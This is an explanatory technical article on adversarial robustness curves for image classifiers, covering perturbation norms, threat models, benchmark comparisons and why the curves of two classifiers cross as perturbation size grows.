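# Comparing classifiers' robustness when their robustness curves cross

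## What a robustness curve is and what it means for two to cross

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" for an email or "truck" for a photograph. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier mislabel it. In images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. A classifier's adversarial robustness is its ability to label inputs correctly despite such changes. Researchers usually report it as a single number, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each one by up to a stated amount.

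A robustness curve plots a classifier's share of correct answers against the size of the perturbation, from zero upwards. One classifier may do well under tiny perturbations but fail on many inputs under slightly larger ones, while another makes more mistakes on unperturbed inputs but loses accuracy slowly. If the curves of two classifiers cross, one is more robust against smaller perturbations and the other against larger ones, so neither can be called more robust overall until someone decides which sizes matter.

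### Perturbations, norms and threat models

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. Its size depends on the yardstick, and most work uses one of the ℓp norms:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one coordinate, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
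- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ |δᵢ|.
- ℓ0 is the number of coordinates that change at all (strictly speaking not a norm, though the name has stuck).

Perturbation sizes in different norms are not comparable. For example, each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, gives a perturbation of size 0.031 in ℓ∞, 1.74 in ℓ2 and 96.4 in ℓ1. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, point out that a perturbation's ℓ∞ size never exceeds its ℓ2 size, which never exceeds its ℓ1 size. So at the same numerical limit, the ℓ∞ attacker has the most perturbations to choose from, and a classifier's ℓ∞ curve never lies above its ℓ2 or ℓ1 curve.

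The norm is one part of a threat model, which describes the attacker a classifier is supposed to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or one particular wrong label. In malware detection, perhaps only passing a malicious file as harmless counts. Knowledge ranges from full access to the model's parameters to only its answers to queries. Capabilities include the distance measure and the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. This largest size is written ε and also called the budget.

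A robustness curve holds all of this fixed except ε. Usually the attacker knows everything about the classifier and succeeds by causing any wrong label. Changing one of the fixed parts can change the curve. For example, an attacker who needs one particular wrong label needs at least as large a perturbation as one who accepts any, so the curve for the first attacker is at least as high. The set-up also assumes that a change of size ε does not change the true label, which is plausible for small ε but false for large ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp limits match real threats poorly, but defend using them because they are precise and because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

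### From distances to a curve

Fix a classifier f, a norm, and an input x whose true label is y. The minimal adversarial distance of x is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong:

$$d(x) = \min\{\, \|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq y \,\}$$

If the classifier already gets x wrong, the attacker need do nothing and d(x) = 0. (For continuous inputs a careful author writes an infimum instead of a minimum. The difference affects the curve only at isolated sizes.)

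For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance has a formula. The classifier computes a score w·x + b and picks the label by its sign. An attacker who may change each coordinate by up to ε can shift the score by at most ε Σ|wᵢ|, by moving every coordinate according to the sign of its weight. The score reaches zero when this shift equals |w·x + b|, so the ℓ∞ distance for a correctly classified input is |w·x + b| / Σ|wᵢ|. Göpfert and colleagues show that changing the norm changes only the denominator, which is the same for every input. Another norm therefore only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally, whatever the classifier's accuracy.

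When the decision boundary is curved, however, the shape of the robustness curve can depend on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues place points around a parabola, all at ℓ2 distance 1 from it. The ℓ2 curve drops from one to zero in a single step, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves for the same points and classifier drop in several steps.

A classifier withstands every perturbation of size up to ε on input x exactly when d(x) is larger than ε. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore

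$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \Pr[\, d(x) > \varepsilon \,]$$

and on a test set it is simply the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε. The shape of the curve follows from this. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, since the inputs with a distance above zero are the ones that the classifier gets right unperturbed. It never rises, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make every smaller change. Statisticians call a function of this kind a survival function: it is the curve that shows what share of patients are still alive after t months, with perturbation size in place of time. On a test set of n inputs the curve is a staircase, and each input pulls it down by 1/n at its own distance.

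Robust accuracy at a single perturbation size is one point on the robustness curve. If it is 0.4 at 8/255, then 40% of the distances exceed 8/255, but they might exceed it slightly or by a lot. The other 60% of the inputs might have failed at 7/255 or at zero.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, object to thinking in terms of smallest perturbations. They argue that a real attacker will use the whole budget and aim for an error that the classifier makes with high confidence. This is sound advice for attacking, especially when the attacker has to work on a substitute for the real model, but it doesn't change the definition of the curve. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can cause an error on an input with d(x) = 3/255, whether they use 3/255 or the whole budget.

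For a neural network, d(x) is usually intractable to compute. If an attack finds a successful perturbation, d(x) is no larger than that perturbation, so attacks give an upper bound on the curve. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) describes robustness verification as proving that the smallest successful perturbation is larger than a given ε. Such a proof is called a certificate, and certificates give a lower bound on the curve.

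### Ten inputs, two classifiers

Suppose that two classifiers, A and B, face the same ten test inputs, and that someone knows every minimal adversarial distance exactly. In units of 1/255, in ℓ∞, the distances are:

- classifier A: 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9
- classifier B: 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13

Classifier A misclassifies one of the ten unperturbed inputs, and B misclassifies three. Each classifier's robustness curve shows, for every perturbation size, the fraction of the ten inputs whose distance exceeds that size.

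| Size ε (in 1/255) | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | A |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | tie |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | B |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |
| 9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | B |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.2 | B |
| 11 | 0.0 | 0.2 | B |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.1 | B |
| 13 | 0.0 | 0.0 | tie |

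Both curves are flat between the listed sizes. A's curve is higher at every size below 3/255. The curves are equal from 3/255 up to 4/255, and B's is higher from 4/255 until it reaches zero at 13/255.

A crossing is a perturbation size at which the order of two classifiers' robust accuracies reverses. When the curves are staircases, the order can reverse at a single step or across a flat stretch where the curves coincide, as it does here. At 3/255 each classifier still gets six inputs right, but the curves don't show whether they are the same six.

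Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as the usual ℓ∞ perturbation sizes for CIFAR-10. Someone who tested A and B only at 2/255 would report that A is more robust, by 0.8 to 0.6. At 4/255, B is ahead by a single input, and at 8/255 by 0.4 to 0.1. All three results are correct, but each applies to a different attacker, and a reader who saw only one would not know that the ranking changes with perturbation size.

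One classifier dominates another over a range of sizes when its curve is at least as high everywhere in the range and higher somewhere. A dominates B from 0 to 3/255, and B dominates A from 3/255 to 13/255, but neither dominates over the range from 0 to 8/255. A crossing therefore complicates the choice between classifiers only if it falls inside the range that matters to the person choosing. Someone certain that no attacker can exceed 2/255 can choose A. Two curves can also cross more than once. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two separate finite sets of perturbation sizes, there are data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the higher curve at every size in the first set and the other has the higher curve at every size in the second.

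### The margin curve

Göpfert and colleagues also define the margin curve, which is easy to confuse with the robustness curve but ignores whether the original prediction was right. It shows how many inputs keep their predicted label under every perturbation up to ε. Stated as a share of unchanged predictions, it always starts at 1.

The difference is clearest for a classifier that labels every photograph "truck". No perturbation changes its output, so its margin curve stays at 1 at every perturbation size. Its robustness curve on CIFAR-10, where one test image in ten is a truck, is flat at 0.1.

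Using margin curves can also move a crossing. Suppose it takes a perturbation of size 20/255 to change the prediction on each of the four inputs that are initially misclassified (one by A, three by B). The margin curves count those inputs as survivors, which raises A's curve by 0.1 and B's by 0.3 at every size in the table. Both curves then start at 1. A's lead used to run from 0 up to 3/255, but now runs only from 1/255 up to 2/255, and B leads from 3/255. A's lead shrinks because it came mostly from higher accuracy, which margin curves don't measure.

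Papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input, as Carlini and colleagues note, so the definition is worth checking before comparing published numbers. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, define "adversarial frequency" as the share of inputs whose distance to a change of label is at most ε. They measure from the label that the network predicts, so one minus their quantity is the margin curve. (They also use ρ for the distance itself, which could confuse anyone reading their formulas alongside the ones above.) *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) likewise defines local robustness as the absence of any nearby input on which the network's output differs from its output on the original. An evaluator who counts inputs by that definition has to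 discard those the network misclassified before comparing the count with robust accuracy.

Göpfert and colleagues, and later Risse and colleagues, plot robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy. Their curves therefore rise where the ones here fall, and the better classifier has the lower curve. The curves cross at the same perturbation sizes in either plot.

### Where the idea came from

Plotting performance against the strength of an attack began in computer security. Biggio and Roli date the first adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few words. The same weakness in deep networks drew wide attention ten years later. Biggio, Fumera and Roli turned such tests into a general procedure in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017; first published in a journal in 2014). The evaluator describes the attacker, simulates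 the attack, and repeats it at increasing strength.

Their spam experiment produced something close to a modern robustness curve. They trained eight filters, using two kinds of linear classifier with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words, on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. The simulated spammer knew each filter completely and could insert or disguise up to a set number of words per message, which is an ℓ0 budget. The vertical axis showed how much spam a filter caught while wrongly blocking at most a tenth of legitimate mail. With no attack, the eight filters performed almost alike. Under attack their performance diverged, and all had fallen to zero by the time the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words. A logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed ahead of the others at every budget, so the choice of filter didn't depend on the budget.

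The curves crossed in an experiment by Biggio and colleagues, who compared two settings of a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags the rest. One setting did slightly better on clean data but fell behind once malicious samples made up about 1% of the training data. This is an early published crossing, although the horizontal axis measured how much of the training data the attacker had poisoned rather than how far an input had moved. Biggio and Roli later named such plots "security evaluation curves" and illustrated them with two hypothetical classifiers, where the one that is more accurate without an attack becomes the worse one as the attack grows stronger.

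In 2019, Carlini and colleagues added the practice to the routine advice for testing defences, recommending that evaluators plot accuracy against budget. They noted that this takes little extra work with an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, because the evaluator can sort the distances and sweep a threshold across them. They mainly wanted to catch faulty evaluations. An attack that succeeds less often with a larger budget is broken, and if accuracy doesn't reach zero at any budget, the evaluator probably applied the attack incorrectly.

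Göpfert and colleagues introduced the name "robustness curve" in the same year because they wanted to study robustness without arbitrarily choosing one ε. They drew their curves for small artificial problems. Risse and colleagues then used the curves mainly to compare classifiers, and opened with a toy example more extreme than A and B. In it, two classifiers both separate the data perfectly. The first is right on every input at some size ε but wrong on every input at 2ε, while the second is right on half the inputs at both sizes.

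## How often published classifiers change places as the perturbation grows

Published comparisons usually report only one or a few points on each curve. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single perturbation size, and five for a handful. Five covered the whole range. Three of those studied randomized smoothing, a defence that gives each input its own guaranteed perturbation size and so produces a curve without extra work. Another derived a theoretical bound, and only one measured complete curves without relying on randomization.

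RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, also ranks CIFAR-10 models at a single ℓ∞ perturbation size. It uses their robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. According to the RobustBench documentation, the maintainers began with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and common image corruptions because researchers had studied those settings most, and they invite better attacks. A better attack can lower a model's score at the reference size, but it doesn't add results at other sizes. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard reference sizes for CIFAR-10 as 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, they are 40, 3.0 and 4/255.

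One point is enough if the order of the models is much the same at other sizes.

### Early crossings

The five CIFAR-10 networks that Risse and colleagues compared share one small architecture, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, but their training differs:

- ST is standard training, with no attention to robustness.
- AT is adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attack has perturbed.
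- KW, named after Wong and Kolter, minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss.
- MMR + AT combines adversarial training with maximum margin regularization, which pushes decision boundaries away from the training points.
- MMR-UNIV enlarges the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ margins together, with the aim of resisting every ℓp norm.

Converted from robust error to robust accuracy, their ℓ∞ results are:

| Size ε | ST | AT | KW | MMR + AT | MMR-UNIV |
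|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 4/255 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 8/255 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. Four of the ten pairs change order somewhere in the table. Some of these reversals are slight. Adversarial training trails MMR-UNIV by only one percentage point at 8/255, but it goes from five points ahead of KW at 1/255 to nineteen behind at 8/255.

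This table alone is not enough to conclude that the curves of strong classifiers cross, because these networks are weak. The best of them gets 27% right at 8/255, while the best model that Scionis and colleagues tested gets 67.9%. The MMR + AT network had trained only against perturbations of up to 2/255.

The robustness curves of larger networks also cross. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, and plotted accuracy against perturbation budget separately for each attack. Two of the CIFAR-10 models, PGD-AT and TRADES, were adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. TRADES adds an explicit trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

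PGD-AT is more accurate than TRADES with no attack, by 87.3% to 84.9%. TRADES leads by 56.8% to 48.3% at 8/255 under BIM, an iterative gradient attack. Dong and colleagues report that TRADES is still ahead at 0.05, or about 13/255, but behind at 0.15, or about 38/255. So the curves cross at least twice, once below 8/255 and once above 13/255. The second crossing probably matters to few people, since 38/255 is nearly five times the perturbation size used in training.

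Another pair in the same tables changes places within the usual range of perturbation sizes. Random self-ensemble (RSE) injects noise into the network and averages its predictions. Convex is a certified defence from the same line of work as KW. RSE is more accurate on unperturbed images, at 86.1% against 66.3%, but under BIM at 8/255 Convex is more accurate, at 34.3% against 23.5%.

The median minimal perturbations that Dong and colleagues publish narrow down where the curves for RSE and Convex cross. Under BIM, the median is 0.018 for RSE and 0.016 for Convex, so at 0.017, a little over 4/255, RSE still gets at least half of the images right and Convex at most half. This implies that the curves cross between 0.017 and 8/255. Someone who ran only DeepFool, another gradient attack, would have missed the crossing, because RSE is still ahead at 8/255 under that attack, with 35.9% accuracy to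 Convex's 32.9%.

The ranking of two classifiers can also reverse depending on what the attacker knows. Under NES, an attack that uses only the network's output scores, RSE has 79.7% accuracy at 8/255 and TRADES has 66.7%. Under BIM, TRADES is ahead by more than 30 points. Dong and colleagues attribute RSE's resistance to NES to its random outputs, which make the attack's gradient estimate unreliable.

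They also found that the order of two models can change with the number of attack iterations at a fixed perturbation budget. This isn't a crossing, because the true robustness curves don't depend on the number of iterations. It means the shorter attack missed successful perturbations on at least one of the models.

Studies that use different perturbation budgets can also reach opposite conclusions. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe two 2021 studies that compared convolutional networks with Transformers, the two main families of image classifier. One found Transformers more robust, and the other found them no more robust. Liu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the different budgets, and they used robustness curves for their own benchmark of 55 ImageNet models.

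### Rank changes among thirty robust models

Scionis and colleagues tested 20 robust models on CIFAR-10 (C1 to C20) and ten on ImageNet (I1 to I10), many of them from RobustBench. They attacked 1,000 images per model in each of four norms (ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞), using combinations of minimum-norm attacks that give the whole robustness curve. They also ran AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes and re-ranked the models at each one to see how stable a leaderboard's order is.

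On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations, 17 of the 20 models move by at least five places in the ranking over the range of perturbation sizes. On ImageNet with ℓ∞ perturbations, all ten models move by at least two places.

Counting how many places models move can make a ranking look more unstable than it is, because the count doesn't reflect how close their scores are. At the ℓ2 reference size, five of the CIFAR-10 models score between 64.2% and 65.8% under AutoAttack, a difference of 16 images in 1,000. Chance alone could reorder models that close. It could also reorder models at the largest perturbations, where they misclassify nearly every image and their order depends on the few they still classify correctly.

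The two crossings that Scionis and colleagues plot involve larger gaps. One is in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, between C19, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and C9, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. C19 leads by 70.3% to 58.9% at the reference size, but C9 is ahead at larger sizes. The other is in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, where I3 leads I1 by 54.1% to 45.3% at 4/255 but falls behind at larger sizes. According to the caption, this is the only ℓ∞ case they observed in which a pair reversed beyond the reference size.

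### Counting the pairs that must cross

Two plotted examples are too few to show how common crossings are, but the published tables allow a partial count. For every model, Scionis and colleagues give the robust accuracy at the reference size and a score proportional to the area under the curve, which they call the Defense Optimality Index. Within a norm and dataset, all the areas run up to the same perturbation size, so a curve that is nowhere below another can't have a smaller area. If a model leads at the reference size but has the smaller area, its curve must therefore be lower at some other size, and the two curves cross. The count that follows is calculated from their tables and is not a result they report.

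In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, I3 has the highest accuracy at the reference size but only the fourth-largest area:

| Model | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Area score |
|---|---|---|
| I3 | 54.1 | 75.0 |
| I9 | 54.0 | 83.9 |
| I10 | 53.1 | 82.0 |
| I4 | 51.3 | 79.5 |

I3's curve must therefore cross those of I9, I10 and I4. On CIFAR-10, C4 leads C6 at 8/255 by 67.9% to 66.7%, but C6 has the larger area score, 87.7 against 83.8, so their curves cross too.

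This seems to conflict with the caption about I1 and I3. They can both be true if I3 trails I9, I10 and I4 only at sizes below 4/255, because the caption is about reversals beyond the reference size, and the area under a curve doesn't show where the curve is low.

For I9, however, that would take a large gap. I9's area is about 1.12 times I3's. Because a robustness curve never rises, I3 is at or above 54.1% everywhere below 4/255, so its area is at least 0.541 × 4/255. If the whole difference in area arose below 4/255, I3 would have to trail I9 by an average of more than six percentage points over that range and then draw level at 4/255. It seems more likely that I9 also overtakes I3 somewhere beyond the reference size, and that the caption's list is incomplete.

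Repeating the comparison for every pair of models gives the following counts. The last column is the rank correlation between the order at the reference size and the order by area. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Data and norm | Pairs | Pairs that must cross | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 190 | 2 | above 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 190 | 28 | 0.80 |
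| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 190 | 4 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 45 | 2 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 45 | 2 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 45 | 4 | 0.92 |

In total, the measured curves must cross in 42 of 705 comparisons, or 6%. The real number is higher, because the method misses crossings when the same model leads both at the reference size and by area. I3 and I1 are such a pair, and their curves visibly cross.

However, a few of the 42 depend on very small differences. In ℓ∞, C18 leads C1 by three images in 1,000 under the minimum-norm attacks, but C1 leads by one image under AutoAttack.

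For ℓ∞, the table mostly supports relying on leaderboards. On CIFAR-10, no model moves by more than two places between the reference ranking and the area ranking. On ImageNet, I3 drops from first to fourth, and no other model moves by more than one place. Someone who chose a CIFAR-10 model by its accuracy at 8/255 would rarely badly misjudge its robustness over the whole range, but might well pick the wrong one of the top three.

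Many pairs of curves are far apart. Scionis and colleagues plot C6 and C9 in ℓ∞, and C6 is higher at every perturbation size, with 66.7% against 36.0% at 8/255. They use this pair to show how an evaluator can save effort. Once a brief attack has pushed a new model's measured curve below an established model's, the evaluator can stop, because further attacks can only lower the new model's curve.

The exception is ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, where 28 pairs must cross. Nineteen of these involve C8 or C9, the only two models in the set trained against ℓ1 perturbations. At the reference size, C8 ranks 14th, with 62.2%, and C9 ranks 15th, but by area they rank third and seventh. Without these two models, nine of the remaining 153 pairs must cross, about 6%. So most of the reversals that this method can detect in ℓ2 come from comparing models trained against different kinds of perturbation. This difference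 in training doesn't explain all crossings, since I3, I9, I10 and I4 were all trained against ℓ∞.

### Rankings in different norms

The order of the CIFAR-10 models changes much more from one norm to another than it does between the reference size and the whole curve. These are the ranks by area score of five of the models:

| Model | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
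| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

A reversal between norms, like a crossing, means that a model's place in one ranking may be a poor guide to its place in another, though the two are different things. C10 and C11 are useful to compare because they come from the same paper and share an architecture, ResNet-18. C11 ranks higher in three of the four norms, and C10 ranks higher in ℓ∞.

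An apparent disagreement between norms can also come from crossings within each norm. Risse and colleagues compared MMR-UNIV with an MMR + AT network trained against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.1. The MMR + AT network is more robust at 2/255 in ℓ∞, but MMR-UNIV is more robust at 0.1 in ℓ2. The full sets of curves look much alike in the two norms, and both contain several crossings, so part of the disagreement comes from where the two reference sizes fall along the curves. A reader who saw only the results at these two customary sizes would conclude that each network suits a different norm.

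Rankings don't always differ this much between norms. Scionis and colleagues tested ten ImageNet models, all trained against ℓ∞, and the models rank similarly in all four norms. I4 is first by area in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 and third in ℓ∞, and I9 and I10 are in the top four in every norm.

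## Why robustness curves cross

A robustness curve shows how a classifier's minimal adversarial distances are distributed. Classifier A's lead over B at perturbation size ε is the share of inputs with distance at most ε under B minus the same share under A. The curves cross when this lead changes sign, which happens if B has more inputs at very small distances and A has more at moderate ones, as in the ten-input example.

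The area under a complete curve equals the average distance, so the curves of two classifiers with the same average distance either coincide or cross. More generally, any change that moves a decision boundary farther from some inputs and closer to others can make the new curve cross the old one.

### Accurate but fragile features

A classifier may be most accurate when it combines many weakly predictive features, but an attacker can often shift all of them at once. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution in which this effect can be calculated exactly. Each input has a label y, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Its first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other m features come from normal distributions with mean ηy and variance 1. Because η is small, each of these features is only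 weakly correlated with the label.

One way to classify these inputs is to ignore x₁, average the m weak features and take the sign. Multiplied by y, this average is normally distributed with mean η and standard deviation 1/√m. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by ε against the label, which shifts the average by ε too. The averaging classifier's robust accuracy is therefore

$$\rho_{\text{avg}}(\varepsilon) = \Phi\big((\eta - \varepsilon)\sqrt{m}\big)$$

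where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Another way is to use only the sign of x₁. Since x₁ is always −1 or +1, an attacker needs a perturbation of size 1 to cancel it, so this classifier's curve stays at p up to ε = 1 and then drops to zero.

The curves cross at ε = η − Φ⁻¹(p)/√m, which is about 0.072 when m = 100, η = 0.2 and p = 0.9. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls from 97.7% at ε = 0 to 84.1% at 0.1, 50% at 0.2 and 2.3% at 0.4, while the single-feature classifier stays at 90% throughout. Adding weak features while keeping η√m fixed leaves the averaging classifier's accuracy at ε = 0 unchanged but moves the crossing towards zero. With 10,000 features and η = 0.02, the curves cross at about 0.0072.

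On this distribution, every classifier that beats the single-feature one on unperturbed inputs falls behind it by the time ε reaches 2η, provided 2η is less than 1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) once ε reaches 2η. If the classifier is more accurate than p, then δ is below 1 − p and the bound is below p, which is the single-feature classifier's robust accuracy at that ε. The bound holds because an attacker with a budget of 2η can make the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. An input with a correct x₁ then looks like an ordinary input of the other class whose x₁ is wrong. To be more accurate than p, a classifier must label those ordinary inputs correctly, so it mislabels the attacked ones.

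Ordinary and adversarial training produce these two kinds of classifier. Tsipras and colleagues show this for a linear support vector machine, with slightly larger η and p at most 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% accuracy, but less than 1% robust accuracy for perturbations of size 2η or more. Minimising the adversarial loss gives a robust accuracy of p at every perturbation size below 1.

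They found a similar pattern on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A linear classifier with ordinary training put weight even on features that barely correlate with the label, while a robust one put none on them. They also made a classifier robust without adversarial training by leaving out the weakly correlated features. Putting features back raised accuracy and lowered robustness. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since only the features changed and the training method stayed the same. Medical images also have such features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that networks restricted to features that an ℓ∞ attacker can override with a perturbation of at most 4/255 still classify medical images well above chance.

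Accuracy and robustness do not always conflict like this. Göpfert and colleagues also plotted curves for a distribution that Preetum Nakkiran proposed in 2019, in which every feature equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. With 10,000 features, a linear classifier that takes the sign of their sum is about 98% accurate, but an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.04 can cut that to about 2%. A classifier that rounds each feature to −1 or +1 before summing is just as accurate and keeps its accuracy at every perturbation size below 1. It dominates the linear classifier, so the curves don't cross. The fragility came from the choice of a linear classifier, not from the data.

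Whether the curves cross also depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training examples, adversarial training can raise ordinary accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The adversarially trained network may then be ahead even at perturbation size zero. With the full training sets, ordinary accuracy fell as the attack used in training grew stronger.

### The perturbation size used in training

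In adversarial training, the developer has to choose how large the training perturbations may be. A larger training size usually costs accuracy at small test sizes and gains it at large ones, so two networks that differ in nothing else can have crossing curves. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations. They trained networks with PGD (projected gradient descent, an iterative gradient attack) at 8/255, 16/255 and 24/255, and counted a test image as robust only if 320 attacks all failed on it. All sizes in this table are in units of 1/255, and the entries are robust accuracies in per cent:

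| Test size | Trained at 8 | Trained at 16 | Trained at 24 | Trained at 24, raised gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1 | 68.9 | 10.9 | 58.4 |
| 4 | 67.7 | 58.0 | 10.6 | 49.1 |
| 8 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 10.3 | 41.1 |
| 12 | 26.6 | 33.6 | 10.1 | 32.1 |
| 16 | 12.3 | 22.7 | 10.0 | 23.8 |
| 24 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 32 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 8.7 | 3.1 |

The robustness curves of the networks trained at 8/255 and 16/255 cross almost exactly at 8/255, the usual reference size. A leaderboard using that size would show the networks as tied, although one is 16 points more accurate on unperturbed images and the other classifies nearly twice as many images correctly at 16/255.

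Training at 24/255 from the start failed. The resulting network gets about one image in ten right at every perturbation size, much like a classifier that gives every image the same label. It still has the highest curve in the table at 32/255, because all the others have fallen below 9%. A crossing with such a network is not useful for comparing robustness. Training at 24/255 worked when Ding and colleagues raised the perturbation size gradually from zero over the first 50 passes through the data.

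They explain both results by how a training step changes a single input's distance to the decision boundary. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst perturbation of the chosen size. If the input's distance is larger than that size, the step raises a lower bound on the distance. If it is smaller, the step raises only an upper bound, and the distance may shrink. To check this, they tracked the ℓ2 distances of 500 training images. After training at a fixed size of 2.5, some images had distances well above 2.5, but 37.8% had distances below 0.05. After MMA training, their own method, which adjusts the size for each image, 20.4% were below 0.05. Fixed-size training had made easy images more robust than necessary while many hard ones stayed next to the boundary.

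Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, ran a similar experiment at smaller sizes, with two architectures and three datasets. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with sizes again in units of 1/255, were:

| Training size | Test size 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
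| 2 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

They call the pattern "diagonal dominance" because the best network at each test size is nearly always the one trained at that size. The outer columns show that the curves of all ten pairs of networks cross, because accuracy falls with every increase in training size on unperturbed images and rises with every increase at 8/255. The same is true for the other five combinations of architecture and dataset, so all 60 pairs cross.

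The table also shows roughly where to expect a crossing. If we interpolate linearly between the test sizes, the curves for networks with neighbouring training sizes (1 and 2, 2 and 4, or 4 and 8) cross within about 40% of the smaller training size in all 18 cases. The crossing at 8/255 in Ding and colleagues' results also fits this pattern. Hou and Liu used only a 20-step PGD attack by default, so a stronger attack would probably lower many of the numbers in the table and shift the estimated crossings somewhat. It is unlikely to remove all the crossings, because most of the gaps in the outer columns are several points wide.

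By contrast, only a few pairs of the leaderboard models in the previous section had to cross in ℓ∞. That count was a minimum, but the difference is probably partly because developers train for the perturbation size that the leaderboard uses to rank models. Anyone comparing two published defences should therefore first check the perturbation sizes used in training. Hou and Liu cite a 2020 result by Gowal and colleagues that ordinary adversarial training can match the trade-off of TRADES just by changing this size. If so, a crossing between two methods may only reflect different perturbation sizes in training.

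Training on a mixture of perturbation sizes doesn't remove the crossings. In the tests by Hou and Liu, a ResNet-18 trained on sizes drawn uniformly scored 87.6% on unperturbed images and 39.2% at 8/255, close to the network trained at 4/255. Its curve still crosses that of the network trained at 8/255. Hou and Liu's own method comes close to the best entry in every column of the table, with 93.9% on unperturbed images and 45.2% at 8/255. But their network takes the perturbation size as an extra input and adjusts its features to it, so the scores at different sizes come from different classifiers and don't form a single robustness curve. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget has to pick one setting, and each setting has its own curve.

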